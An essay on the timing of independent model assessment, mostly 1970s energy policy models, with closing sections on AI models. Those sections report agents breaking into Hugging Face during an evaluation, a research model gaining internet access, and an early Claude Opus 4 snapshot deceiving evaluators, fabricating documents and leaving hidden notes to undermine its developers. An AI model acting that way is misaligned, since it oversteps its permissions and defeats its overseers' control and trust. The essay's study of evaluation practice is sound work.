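# When outside assessors should examine a model: during its development or near its completion

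## What outside assessment of a model is and when it can take place

Third-party assessment is the examination of a model by people outside both the team that built it and the organization that will use it. "Model" can mean two fairly different things. A policy or simulation model is a computer program that represents a real system, such as the US coal market, so that analysts can estimate the possible effects of a new tax or a higher oil price. An AI model is a program that has acquired its abilities through training on large amounts of data, and people use it directly to write text or code or to carry out tasks on a computer. People who rely on either kind of model usually cannot check it themselves; for example, an official who reads an energy forecast rarely sees the equations behind it.

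An early assessment begins while the developer, the team or company that builds the model, is still working on it. Simulation specialists call this "concurrent". A late assessment begins when the model is complete or nearly so. Early assessors may spend weeks on parts that the developer later discards, while late assessors may find a serious fault a few days before the planned release.

### Verification and validation

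Most assessments combine verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, with validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, recall that writers before 1970 often swapped the two words or used one for both. A well-known 1967 article with "verification" in its title was about methods of validation. Usage became standard only by the mid-1980s, so a document from the 1970s may use either word loosely.

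A model can pass verification and still mislead. An energy model that treats every relationship as a straight line may run exactly as its designers intended, but real costs often curve. Verification also involves more than checking that programmers have coded every equation correctly. *Guidelines for Model Evaluation* (1979), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives the example of a program that divides by a number very close to zero and produces a meaningless result.

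A forecast cannot be compared with what happened until the outcome is known. Wood and Mason (1979), in *Recommendations Concerning Energy Information Model Documentation, Public Access, and Evaluation*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study for the Department of Energy, concluded that the assessor can therefore only trace backward through the decisions that went into building and using the model. Much of the evidence about a forecasting model's quality lies in how its developers built it, which is a large part of why the timing of an assessment matters.

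GAO wanted evaluators to describe a model's strengths, weaknesses and appropriate uses, and to compare it with the user's other tools. Assessment is also not certification, which would guarantee that the model's results are accurate enough for a particular application. GAO considered such a guarantee unattainable for large policy models.

Having a party separate from the developer do both kinds of checking is usually called independent verification and validation. The practice came from software engineering. Saul Gass, an operations researcher who helped GAO with its guidelines, discussed applying it to complex models in 1977. Sargent and Balci report that it became popular for large policy and defense models. Industrial users mostly avoid it because it is expensive.

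### Why the question arose in the 1970s

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the US government came to rely heavily on computer models of energy supply and demand. The most prominent was the Project Independence Evaluation System, which the Federal Energy Administration built under severe time pressure for a report in November 1974. Critics called it the "pocket pistol of the President", a phrase Wood and Mason cite to illustrate the mood. Members of Congress feared that government analysts were too close to the petroleum industry, that the White House was influencing the analysis, and that nobody else could reproduce the results.

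In 1974 the chairman of a House committee asked GAO to review the model. GAO's staff found that no guidelines existed for such a review, but they proceeded without them. GAO's *Review of the 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System* (1976) credited the agency with an innovative framework but found serious problems, including in how the agency estimated oil and gas supply and the response of demand to price. Nobody had systematically validated the whole system. The agency told GAO that it had verified the model extensively, but it had kept no record of the work.

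Congress responded in August 1976 by creating the Professional Audit Review Team, with one member from each of six agencies and GAO in the chair, to audit the government's energy data and models every year. The team's first report came out in December 1977. Its central finding, which David Wood quotes in a survey published by the National Bureau of Standards in 1981, was that the models had not earned credibility because "documentation, verification, and validation have been neglected." The team concluded that people outside the agency had practically no way of knowing whether the modelers had built the models properly or used them correctly, though it did not conclude that the models were wrong.

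Giving the public access did not fix this by itself. The 1976 law gave any member of the public the right to run the Project Independence model for a reasonable fee, but three years later Wood and Mason knew of nobody who had asked to. They also report that when the agency sent the model to a federal software center at Argonne National Laboratory, the staff there found tapes in a different format from the one in the documentation and programs that produced arithmetic errors. The model also depended on a commercial package that the center could lease for only six months. By October 1979 the staff had the model running, but its output still did not entirely match the agency's.

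Wood reads the auditors' second report, GAO's *Activities of the Energy Information Administration* (1979), as finding things much improved. By then the Energy Information Administration had taken over the models, issued interim documentation standards, and begun to control changes to its models. But the auditors still identified the office that ran the forecasting models as the part of the agency most open to influence.

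### The assessment laboratory at MIT

Electric utilities also had reason to worry about these models, since federal agencies were using them to set requirements for power plants. The utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had been hiring individual investigators to assess one model at a time. Richard Richels of EPRI called these "one-shot" efforts in a paper for a January 1979 symposium. Because each investigator started more or less from scratch, EPRI paid the MIT Energy Laboratory to set up a permanent group, at first on a one-year trial. The MIT Model Assessment Group's *Independent assessment of energy policy models* (1978) covered the first two cases, the Baughman-Joskow Regionalized Electricity Model and the Wharton Annual Energy Model.

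Richels lists three aims for the laboratory:

- to give the users of models the information they need to use them intelligently;
- to give the builders feedback that helps them correct and improve their models;
- to develop the methods of model assessment itself.

The first two aims are hard to combine. Neil Goldman and James Gruhl, who worked in the MIT group, point out in the same proceedings that an assessor who suggests improvements has to deal with a series of versions, while one who wants to establish a model's credibility needs a single version settled at the start, usually called a frozen version. The purpose of an assessment therefore affects when it should take place. Builders benefit most from criticism while the model is still changing, whereas users want a judgment on the version that will produce the numbers.

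EPRI judged the trial a success and by 1981 had turned the project into a standing program. Much of the record of this period comes from people who carried out or paid for assessments, which is a reason to be slightly skeptical of their enthusiasm. Their account of how to do the work is more useful and quite specific.

### Four depths of assessment

Goldman and Gruhl write that the assessor could be the model's builder, its sponsor, an independent third party, a forum of several builders, or several third parties. The builder can assess the model cheaply, since nobody knows it better, but will have trouble convincing anyone else. Goldman and Gruhl also distinguish four depths of assessment, each of which gives the assessor more material to work with than the last.

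A literature review uses only what the developer and others have published. David Kresge, who reported on the first two MIT assessments at the same symposium, thought such a review useful mainly as description, because published accounts are too condensed for judging whether a model is valid.

In an overview assessment, the assessor also reads the computer code and unpublished technical papers but still does not run the model. Kresge considered the code the most valuable material because a program has to spell out every operation, but he warned that reading it can take more programming skill than writing it did. The main product is a list of "critical points" where other experts might disagree with the modelers and the disagreement would probably change the results. An overview can seldom settle these disagreements.

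An audit can show that a model behaves strangely without showing why. To find out why, the assessor needs experiments. In an independent audit, the assessor designs test runs and watches the developer carry them out. Kresge considered the watching essential because small choices in how someone sets up a run can alter the outcome.

An in-depth assessment gives the assessor control of the model and its data. This lets the assessor rewrite parts of the structure and see what changes, which an audit rarely allows. An in-depth assessment is much slower and more expensive than an audit, and Kresge suggested doing an audit first in most cases because it might make the in-depth assessment unnecessary.

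Goldman and Gruhl say that the depth of assessment worth paying for depends most of all on the model's maturity. A very mature model probably justifies the expense of an in-depth assessment, while an overview or an audit of an immature one may be enough to reach the major conclusions. The model's size and complexity, the cost of each run, and any earlier assessments matter too. Traditionally, they add, builders did in-depth assessments of their own models, sponsors did audits, and independent parties could only review the literature. The MIT laboratory was trying to give outsiders the kind of access that only builders used to have.

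Their rule, which seems to call for light assessments early and heavy ones late, is not always followed in practice. An overview depends on code and documents that an unfinished model may not have. The MIT group therefore skipped the overview for the Wharton model, whose builders were still writing the programs, and went straight to an audit. The Regionalized Electricity Model, which had already been used in policy studies, received an overview and then an in-depth assessment.

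### From purpose to use in a policy model

GAO divides the making of a policy model into eleven steps, and other authors divide it differently. Six stages are enough to show when an assessment takes place.

The developer begins with a purpose, such as estimating how a limit on sulfur emissions would change the demand for coal. The developer then decides what the model will represent, what it will take as given from outside, and what it will ignore. The next step is collecting data, which usually requires combining figures from different sources and filling gaps. Programmers turn the equations into code and fix the errors they find. The model is then calibrated by setting its fixed numbers, such as how strongly demand responds to price, so that its behavior fits past observations. Finally, analysts run the model on different scenarios and interpret the results. Developers do not always follow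 this order, and they often return to earlier steps.

Wood and Mason describe each move from one stage to the next as a possible "point of corruption", because the developer has to compromise between the ideal and the feasible. A developer who draws a model's boundary, for example, assumes that whatever lies outside it can be ignored or supplied as an input. An assessor can test that assumption by looking one layer beyond the boundary. Wood and Mason propose that modelers pass information to assessors six times, once after each phase of development. An assessment is early if it begins before the developer has finished the code and calibration, and late if it begins when the model runs and the developer regards it as done or almost done.

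It is hard to say when a policy model is finished. The consulting firm ICF developed its Coal and Electric Utilities Model from a 1976 coal model and documented it under the new name in July 1977. Between September 1977 and September 1978, ICF used the model in three studies for federal agencies and changed it for each one, according to Goldman and Gruhl. ICF then advised readers to give the latest forecasts substantially more credence than the earlier ones. An assessor who insisted on a final version could not have started by the end of those studies.

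In the 1970s, assessors mostly examined models late. GAO's *Ways To Improve Management of Federally Funded Computerized Models* set out a plan for managing federal modeling projects that put evaluation fourth of five phases, after detailed design and just before maintenance. Wood and Mason found that formal evaluation during development was generally absent, apart from modelers' checks on their own work. Few analysts knew how to do it. Development also has no natural stopping places, so it is hard to choose a version to examine, and a sponsor cannot easily judge what an assessment is worth before knowing what the model is worth. Wood and Mason nevertheless advised the Department of Energy to evaluate models in parallel with development, and GAO gave similar advice in its 1979 guidelines.

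### From pretraining to release in an AI model

An AI model's development begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. This can take months. The developer then trains the model's behavior using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Eventually one version becomes the release candidate, which the developer intends to release unless test results give a reason not to. By then the developer's staff may already be working with the model, a stage called internal use. The developer often continues to update the model after release.

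Early assessment of an AI model means examining checkpoints, and late assessment usually means testing the release candidate. Some developers also let outsiders work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. This arrangement, known as embedded assessment, can cover both periods.

The four depths apply only roughly to AI models. An assessor can see every operation an energy model performs by reading its code. The training code of an AI model shows much less about what it will do, because the model's behavior depends on parameters that nobody can read line by line. The assessor therefore learns less from an overview, and test runs matter more. These can start quite early, since even an early checkpoint produces text, while a half-written energy model may produce no output at all. But later training can change the model's answers a great deal, so early answers may not resemble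 those of the finished model.

A developer can also start using a model internally for real work before a release candidate exists, so an assessor who reports before release may still be reporting after the model's first use. In a milder case from energy modeling, the Wharton team had already run policy simulations for an outside study when Kresge came to audit their unfinished model.

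## The case for waiting until the model is nearly complete

Most assessors in the 1970s started late in a model's development, often because that was when a sponsor called them in. But there are also good reasons to choose a late assessment, and a sponsor could reject one of them and still accept the rest.

### What a finished model offers an assessor

An assessment has to be about a particular version of a model. If an assessor spends March examining a version that the developer replaces in April, the report will describe a program that nobody runs any more. Richels called this "the moving target problem" and considered it essential to freeze a single version. An assessor can freeze a half-built model too, but a nearly complete one is much more likely to resemble what people end up using. A finished model also has published results, which the assessor needs in order to confirm that its copy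 gives the same numbers. The MIT group planned "equivalence runs" for this purpose in one of its in-depth assessments.

Goldman and Gruhl argue that credibility calls for one fixed version of a model, so a sponsor who mainly wants to know whether to believe it should let the developer finish improving it first.

Another reason to wait is that documentation takes time to write. Goldman and Gruhl wanted documentation to serve the user who relies on the results, the operator who runs the program, and the analyst who examines it. The analyst needs by far the most, including exact equations, the source of every data input and fully annotated code, because the analyst should be able to replicate the whole model from the documentation. Early in a project, much of this information exists only in the builders' heads, where the analyst can't use it.

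An assessor who waits can also concentrate on the parts of the model that people will actually use. Kresge thought that only models already in use for policy would justify an in-depth assessment, and EPRI kept its detailed assessments for models it intended to use extensively. How a model is used can also change how an assessor judges its design. Goldman and Gruhl judged that the simple structure of ICF's coal model more than made up for its limitations during development, because ICF could easily modify it, so an assessor at that stage might have been right to approve it. Once agencies were making policy with the model, Goldman and Gruhl wanted ICF to consider running a second, dynamic version alongside it as a check.

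Early assessment can also compromise the assessor's independence, because someone who suggests a change, sees the developer adopt it, and later judges the result is partly grading their own work. Kresge's solution was to let assessors suggest improvements but never build them, since assessors who did would become competing modelers. On a stricter view, even suggesting improvements is a problem if the same person gives the final verdict. An assessor who first sees the model after its developers have made all the main design decisions has no stake in them.

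Finally, users want to know whether the version that will produce their numbers suits their question. Sargent (2004), in *Validation and Verification of Simulation Models*, points out that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, so someone has to establish its validity for each question. Many of those questions only come up once the model is in use. Similarly, users of AI models deal with the released version and may never see behavior that an early checkpoint showed.

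### The Regionalized Electricity Model

The MIT group's first in-depth assessment is a good test of these arguments because it examined the Regionalized Electricity Model (REM), which was about as finished as a policy model gets. Martin Baughman and Paul Joskow developed REM between 1972 and 1976. It linked electricity supply and demand with utility finances and regulation in a single framework. They used it in 1976 to study the US nuclear industry and concluded that the industry and the Atomic Energy Commission were substantially overestimating the growth of nuclear power to the end of the century.

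A directory of models from the MIT Energy Laboratory lists REM under "completed research models" and gives its location as the laboratory itself, where the assessors worked. Baughman had moved to the University of Texas, but the "third party" was still assessing a model from its own institution. Waiting until a model is complete does not remove that kind of closeness. However, there is no sign that the MIT group was lenient with REM, and Baughman complained mostly that the group's criticism went too far or missed the point.

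The assessors split into three teams, one for each part of the model. In the overview assessment, they checked line by line that the code carried out the developers' design, and they also reprogrammed the model. Then, with help from a panel of people who worked in the electricity industry, they judged whether the model matched their own understanding of the industry. The documentation was above average for models of this kind, according to Kresge, but in some places it was incomplete or disagreed with the code.

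The draft overview report of summer 1977 went only to the assessors, the developers and EPRI. Baughman considered it seriously flawed and said it contained so many misunderstandings of how REM behaved that stopping there would have damaged the model's reputation and his own. Kresge also thought publishing it would have been a mistake, because some points that looked critical on paper had little effect when the group ran the model. So even with a mature model and fairly good documents, the assessors could not reach reliable conclusions by reading alone.

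For the in-depth stage, the group planned to trace REM's data back to primary sources, re-estimate its parameters, try new equations where the existing ones looked doubtful, and replicate unpublished results. It ended up mostly verifying the code and running sensitivity analyses, in which the assessor changes one parameter or input at a time and sees how much the output changes. Baughman thought "in-depth" was a misleading name for this. He argued that the sensitivity runs had shown how the model behaved but not whether real utilities would behave the same way, which was the question raised in the overview about the supply submodel.

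The group also did not examine some parts of the supply submodel, including the nuclear component. Richels explained that the assessors expected to learn more from the other parts. That may well be true, but the omission is slightly odd because the model's best-known result was about nuclear power. An assessor who starts when the model is nearly complete can see which parts people use, but can still run out of time or money before examining them.

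The most useful findings were about what REM could and could not be used to study. The group thought it well suited to studying changes in fuel prices or in the rate of return that regulators allow. It was unsuitable for studying appliance efficiency standards, because the demand submodel did not represent appliances.

The group also had severe reservations about using REM to study peak-load pricing, which charges customers more at busy times so that they shift some of their use to quieter ones. Utilities describe the pattern of demand with a load duration curve, which shows for how many hours of the year demand exceeds each level. Peak-load pricing is meant to change the shape of that curve, but in REM the analyst had to supply the shape in advance, and it stayed the same however demand changed. Anyone studying the policy therefore had to work out much of its effect outside the model and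 enter the result. Analysts had already applied REM to peak-load pricing, so the warning concerned a real use of the finished model, and it's hard to see how an assessor could have given it in 1973.

### The error in the frozen version

While the MIT group was assessing REM, the developers found a coding error in the part of the model that calculates the economics of building different types of power plant. They corrected it in their version and told the assessors about it in their response to the 1977 overview draft, but the assessors left it in theirs. As a result, according to Baughman, the final report included sensitivity analyses with odd results that the error obviously explained.

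Kresge says that after the overview everyone agreed to base further work on an updated version of the model that corrected some of the errors from the overview report. But Baughman says the group used the code it had originally received. Both may be right, if the update corrected errors the assessors had found but not the one the developers had reported.

The assessors' choice was reasonable because accepting corrections halfway through lets the developer repair each fault as it comes up, and the report then no longer describes any one version. But users gain nothing from results that come from a known mistake. The assessors could have kept the frozen version, rerun the affected experiments with the corrected statement, and published both sets of results.

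Baughman suggested two remedies. The first was to wait to assess a model until its developers were satisfied that their research on it was complete. This would have prevented the problem, but it would also let the developers decide when anyone could examine their work, and REM might have gone unassessed for a long time, since Baughman himself described it as a continuing research tool. The second was a follow-up about six months after the first assessment to verify and document the corrections. This seems better, because the assessor can keep a fixed version and users still hear about the changes. It requires a second round of work, but Kresge expected such updates to be cheap once the assessors knew the model.

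The MIT Model Assessment Group assessed a fixed version of the model but kept changing its own report. The report is dated May 1978, when Baughman, the model's developer, received a draft of two chapters. In December he received a complete text and a letter indicating that no more changes were planned, and he gave his reactions at the January 1979 symposium. The copy he received in February had a significantly different summary and first chapter. Baughman had run into the same difficulty as assessors who examine a model while it is still changing, and he asked for a more structured process in future.

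Baughman nevertheless thought the assessment had made REM's behavior better understood and its limitations more widely known. He and his colleagues corrected all the errors the MIT group had found by reprogramming the model and changed how REM reported shortages of capital. Further changes in response to the in-depth stage were under way in early 1979, but those took more time and effort.

### The Coal and Electric Utilities Model

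The group's next in-depth assessment was of ICF's Coal and Electric Utilities Model. EPRI was interested in it because federal agencies were using it to study new emission standards for coal-burning power plants. The model divides the country into 30 regions that supply coal and 35 that use it, and it separates coal into 40 types by heat and sulfur content. It then finds the cheapest way to meet a given demand for electricity and coal using linear programming, a method that requires every relationship to be a straight line.

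Goldman and Gruhl found ICF's documentation inadequate as an account of the model, even though ICF had already completed several studies with it. They rated those studies very highly as reports to clients. The documentation's flowcharts suggested that the program made one decision after another, but it solved for everything at once. The assessors had to write out the complete set of equations themselves, and they concluded that outsiders could not evaluate, run or modify the model without ICF's help. *An Evaluation of the Coal and Electric Utilities Model Documentation* (1979), by Goldman, Mason and Wood, dealt with the problem separately.

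ICF's clients had never asked for more documentation, and a commercial firm may have good reasons not to make its model easy to copy. Wood and Mason likewise blamed poor documentation mainly on developers and project officers who failed to consider who would need it. If that's right, waiting will not produce the documents unless somebody asks for them.

Goldman and Gruhl also had doubts about the model's structure. Minimizing cost is a fair description of a competitive market, but electric utilities were regulated monopolies. The model needed a great deal of data that did not exist, so ICF had to construct it, and much of the apparent detail in the results rested on assumptions with little or no evidence. The model was also static, which made its results for 30 years ahead suspect.

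This last criticism shows how a late assessment can miss the version of the model in use. The overview assessment of February 1979 was based on documentation from July 1977. In the fall of 1977, for its first study for the Environmental Protection Agency, ICF made what Goldman and Gruhl called a "particularly basic change", which made results for later years depend on those for earlier years. For instance, coal deliveries could not fall below 80 percent of their level in the previous target year. The overview did not explicitly assess this change, even though the model's users were relying on it. The full evaluation, *The ICF, Inc. coal and electric utilities model* (1981), by Wood and Goodman, came out more than two years after ICF had finished the third of its studies for federal agencies.

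### The developer's reply

ICF's C. Hoff Stauffer Jr. spoke at the same symposium. He did not answer the MIT group point by point, but argued that assessors should follow the same steps as the people who build models. In his view, an assessor should first learn how the coal and electricity industries work, decide which questions the model is for, and figure out what ought to happen when a policy changes. The assessor should then look at the model's structure, data and assumptions, and last at its forecasts.

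Stauffer gave an example of what that last step can reveal. ICF had tested the strictest emission standards the Environmental Protection Agency could devise, expecting emissions to fall, but in the model they rose. The standards made new plants more expensive, so utilities got more of their power from older plants, which were much dirtier. Stauffer came to believe the result was valid. An assessor needs a working model to discover something like this, which is a reason to wait, though Stauffer's first three steps do not require a model.

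He also said that nobody needed to review the code. He had never looked at the code of his own model, and he claimed that he and many of his clients could reproduce any of its forecasts from the documentation, the other forecasts and an understanding of the structure. This seems inconsistent with what the MIT group found in the documentation, partly because Stauffer was thinking of people who use the results and never intend to run the model. But the MIT group found errors in REM by reprogramming it, which is a reason to doubt him about code.

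His best objection was that it is silly to review a model apart from the people who run it. He argued that he could compute a present value on his Texas Instruments calculator and his four-year-old son could not, but that this would be a poor reason to criticize the calculator. Harvey Greenberg of the Department of Energy made much the same point about REM, saying that the quality of a study of a halt to nuclear power would have been different if someone other than Baughman had used the model. Freezing the code therefore holds constant only part of what users rely on.

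Kresge replied that if models and modelers were really inseparable, assessors would have to give up or find some other procedure. Richels doubted that anyone could separate the two when analyzing policy, but he thought it desirable to do so when assessing a model, provided the developer took part.

### The cost of a complete assessment

The main objection to late assessment comes from David Wood, who led the MIT group. Sargent reports that in 1986 Wood looked back on outside evaluations of energy models. These ranged from reviews of the developer's own tests to complete verification and validation. Wood concluded that a complete effort on a finished model was extremely costly and time-consuming, especially for what it yielded. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because he had good reason to defend the approach.

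It also fits what happened with REM, where a well-funded team had to scale back its plans. Goldman and Gruhl had warned that working out how far wrong a model's predictions might be could take as long as building the model. A late assessor has to reconstruct years of other people's decisions, and by then some of those people have left.

Sargent therefore advises that anyone assessing a completed model should usually just evaluate the verification and validation that the developer has already done. This is much cheaper, and it keeps several advantages of waiting, including the stable version and the assessor's distance from the design. But it works only if the developer ran the tests and kept the results. GAO could not have followed this advice with the Project Independence model, because its developers had kept no record of their tests. And an assessor who only reviewed Baughman and Joskow's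 tests would probably have missed the errors that the MIT group found when it reprogrammed REM.

Wood's conclusion is about complete assessments, so it doesn't rule out a late audit that concentrates on a few important uses. Such an audit still needs a standard to judge the model against. Sargent wants the developer to specify, before development starts or very soon afterward, how accurate the model has to be. If nobody did so, a late assessor has to choose the standard after the results are known.

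## The case for assessing the model while it is being built

An assessor who joins at the start of a project can find faults in the design before the developer builds on them. The assessor can also ask, before there are any results to defend, how accurate the model has to be, though this smaller advantage alone would hardly justify the trouble of examining an unfinished model.

### Faults in the design

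Suppose a team designing a coal model treats the whole Midwest as a single point. The model will then switch either all the Midwestern power plants of a given type to low-sulfur western coal or none of them. ICF's Stauffer gave this example in the National Bureau of Standards' *Validation and Assessment Issues of Energy Models*, the proceedings of the January 1979 symposium. Stauffer knew from other analyses that the real dividing line moves between Iowa and Ohio, so Illinois might buy western coal while Indiana does not.

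Anyone who knows the coal market could see from a short description of the design that the Midwest shouldn't be treated as one region. If nobody does, the developer will collect average figures for the Midwest, write code that expects one set of figures per region, and calibrate the model on that basis. Splitting the region later means redoing much of that work. Stauffer considered structure the key point in most assessments and thought that if a model failed on it, one might as well not proceed. He was talking about existing models, but his advice makes even more sense when the structure is still being designed.

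Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, explains why faults of this kind take so much work to fix. Developers test a model's output last, and if it isn't accurate enough, they usually have to add detail to the design. More detail tends to require more data, programming and testing, and developers have to repeat verification and validation after every change.

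ICF's own model is a real, though imperfect, example. Goldman and Gruhl point out that, when computing power is limited, the more finely a model divides up its subject, the simpler its equations have to be. ICF chose a simple structure with very fine detail for coal, and then had to fit oil, gas and nuclear power into the same structure with much less detail. Goldman and Gruhl thought this combination "especially dangerous" because the demand for coal depends so heavily on the alternatives, and they had no doubt that it introduced systematic errors.

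By then ICF had been producing results for federal agencies for more than a year, and the best remedy Goldman and Gruhl could suggest was a second model to run alongside the first. In 1976 ICF could have chosen different equations. An early assessor might have approved the design anyway, since even Goldman and Gruhl thought the simple structure was worth its limitations during development. But the uneven treatment of the fuels was visible on paper, and the assessor could at least have asked about it.

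Developers can also accept criticism more easily while the model is being built. George Lady of the Energy Information Administration noted at the same symposium that an assessment tends to prompt changes in the model, because the developer wants to fix each fault right away. If the assessors keep pointing out faults that have already been fixed, they can upset relations among everyone involved. An early assessment is meant to prompt such corrections, but in a late one they are a nuisance, as they were with the coding error in the Regionalized Electricity Model.

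### What the assessor can see along the way

A finished model shows which choices its developers made but usually not which alternatives they rejected or why. If two surveys gave different figures for coal reserves, the program contains only the one the developer picked. An assessor present while the government built the Project Independence model could have kept the record of tests that GAO later found missing.

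*Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur and Nance, 1996) calls for an independent party to record decisions and details from the moment the customer and the developer start to define the problem. The same party can also interpret between them, since they may be using the same words for different things. An assessor brought in near the model's completion cannot do this work.

Observing a very large model's development may also be the only practical way to understand it, since it is easier to follow a model one part at a time than to take it all in at the end. Gruhl and Gruhl (1978), in *Methods and Examples of Model Validation*, thought that models had become so complex that human understanding was of little use for validating them, but that seems too pessimistic.

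The same bibliography describes an early paper from the MIT group's work on assessment, Gruhl and Wood's "Independent Assessment of Complex Models", published in the proceedings of a June 1978 conference in Dallas. According to Gruhl and Gruhl, the paper briefly summarized the validation techniques they had collected. Their own outline of these techniques combines 20 ways of examining or changing a model with seven bases for comparison, such as other models, hand calculations or new data. They thought that about half of the 140 combinations made sense.

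The outline groups the techniques by the part of the model they concern, not by when to use them, but it is fairly easy to tell which ones need a running model. An assessor can examine the historical data and the form of the equations before anyone has written a program, and can check how well an equation fits past observations while the rest of the model is missing. Testing how the forecasts respond to different inputs has to wait until the model runs. An early assessor therefore has plenty to do, but much of it concerns the model's data and equations rather than its behavior.

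### Sargent's concurrent procedure

Sargent describes how a third party can carry out independent verification and validation during development, which he prefers to doing it afterward. For example, a hospital might want a simulation of its emergency department to estimate waiting times.

Before any modeling starts, the developer and the sponsor agree on who will decide whether the model is valid and on a minimum set of tests. They also specify how close the model's waiting times have to be to real ones, perhaps within ten minutes. The users should take part if possible.

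The developer then writes a conceptual model, which describes in words, diagrams and equations how patients arrive, wait and receive treatment. The developer tests its assumptions, for example that patients arrive independently of one another, against the hospital's records. People who know emergency departments judge whether the flowchart or equations are reasonable for the model's purpose. Tracing individual patients through the logic also helps. If these checks reveal an error, the developer revises the conceptual model and checks it again.

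Next, programmers check the program by walking through the code together, and they may reprogram critical parts to see whether they get the same results. They can also try cases where the answer is obvious. For example, if patients arrive faster than the staff can treat them, the queue should keep growing.

Finally, the developer compares the model's waiting times with the hospital's under several sets of conditions. If the two differ too much, the cause could be the data, the conceptual model or the code.

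In the concurrent procedure, the developer gives test results to the assessors as the work proceeds. The assessors evaluate them and tell the developer whether the model is meeting its requirements and, if not, what the problems are. Under Sargent's rule, development should not move to the next stage until the model has satisfied the verification and validation requirements of the current one. At the hospital, nobody would start programming until the assumption about arrivals had been validated.

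In this arrangement, the third party decides whether the model is valid. Sargent does not explicitly say that the assessors have to be satisfied, but they effectively do if the sponsor backs them when they reject the model.

Sargent's 2004 and 2015 accounts give the same rule but differ on who does the testing. In 2004, he wrote only that the developers receive input from the independent team as they build the model, so the assessors could still run their own tests. In the 2015 account, the developers do the testing and give the assessors the results. This arrangement is clearer and probably cheaper, but it makes the assessors more dependent on what the developers thought to test. A late review that covers only the developers' own tests has the same weakness.

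The 2004 account also covers a method that scores each aspect of a model's validity and passes the model if the scores are high enough. Sargent rejected this method, partly because a model can pass and still have a defect that needs correcting. This would be a serious problem for a rule about stages, because a design with a decent average score could go forward with the Midwest still represented as a single point. By 2015 he had dropped scoring from his list of approaches.

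Both times, Sargent presents his preference for concurrent work as an opinion. In 2004 he cited Wood's experience of how much it cost to assess finished models completely, but he did not compare similar projects that outsiders had assessed at different times. The preference is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. He also says that much of the testing takes place at the last stage, when the whole model runs, so by his account even an assessor who starts early has to stay until the end.

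### Fitting the checks around development

A rule that stops work until the model passes is bound to cause trouble in a project with a deadline. Arthur and Nance address this by setting conditions for combining independent checks with software development, and they then apply those conditions to simulation. The checks must run alongside development but remain separate from it. They should complement development and disturb its schedule as little as possible. They must also suit the application and, as far as possible, the developer's usual way of working. The sponsor defines the relationship between the assessors' organization and the developer's in a contract.

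The condition about the schedule is hard to reconcile with Sargent's rule, which delays a project whenever a stage fails. Arthur and Nance address this by starting each check as soon as possible after the corresponding piece of development begins. The developer then seldom has to wait for the assessors, provided they keep up. If they fall behind or find a serious problem, the sponsor has to choose between keeping to the schedule and following the rule. It would be sensible for the contract to state which takes priority.

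Arthur and Nance consider the move from a proposed solution to a written statement of objectives and requirements the most crucial point in a project. The assessors check that the requirements reflect the original problem and that they are complete, consistent and measurable. Later they check that the conceptual model reflects the requirements and that the program reflects the model. They watch the developer's tests, run more if necessary, and report problems to both the customer and the developer. When something changes, they make sure the developer also updates the earlier documents. Updated documents help whoever examines the model later. MIT's assessors, for example, had to work with documents that disagreed with the code.

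But in 1996 hardly anyone who built simulations was doing this. None of the eight textbooks Arthur and Nance examined covered independent verification and validation, and none of the application papers described using it. Arthur and Nance expected early detection of errors to save money and time. That is quite likely for a large project, but they borrowed the argument from software engineering and had no evidence from simulation projects to support it.

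The argument is also weaker for small models. Robinson and Brooks (2010), in *Independent Verification and Validation of an Industrial Simulation Model*, point out that a single modeler often builds an industrial simulation in weeks or months, with the client closely involved. An independent assessment could cost more than the model, and they would rather spend the money on improving the model. A client who has followed the work already knows much of what an early assessor would find. The case for early assessment is strongest for large federal models, because an official who receives a forecast from one lacks that knowledge.

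### Harm before release

Unlike an energy model, which does no harm until somebody acts on its results, an AI model can take actions itself. It may do so during training, in a test, or while the developer's staff use it for their own work. If a model is dangerous, the outside assessor ought therefore to examine it before the developer first gives it the means to do damage, which may be long before there is a release candidate.

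Two events in 2026 made the case for assessing models during development less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

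No one can know whether an outside assessor would have foreseen either problem, but an assessment scheduled for the last weeks before a release could easily have been too late for both. A counterpart to Sargent's rule would be that a developer gives a checkpoint more access or responsibility only after it has passed the checks for that step. Doing this well would require assessors who are present most of the time, which is one argument for embedded assessment.

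### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

The best-known case of outsiders testing an unfinished AI model is Apollo Research's test of an early snapshot, or checkpoint, of Claude Opus 4. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, tested the checkpoint before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. Anthropic published the findings in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report on the models' abilities and risks that it put out at release.

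Apollo placed the snapshot in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes doubled down when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some cases it fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally.

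This case is important to the question of timing because Apollo's advice about internal use could not have been useful if Anthropic's staff had already been relying on the model for months.

Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a user's conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests included an instruction to pursue some goal at all costs. While training the model further to correct this fault, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples prepared for that purpose. Such a mistake is easy to fix during development but would be very hard to identify from the finished model.

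Anthropic's own testers had also found the same willingness to follow harmful instructions, so Apollo doesn't deserve all the credit. The system card doesn't give enough information to tell how much of the correction would have happened without Apollo.

Anthropic also did not repeat Apollo's tests on the later versions. It said it was confident the final model was much less worrying, because newer snapshots obeyed harmful system prompts far less often and its own staff could not get them to behave as badly. It still expected the final model to take the initiative more than earlier Claude models, sometimes in ways that might look like sabotage. Anthropic may well have been right, but Apollo's results described a version the public never used, so the public had to rely on the developer's word that the problem was mostly gone from the released model.

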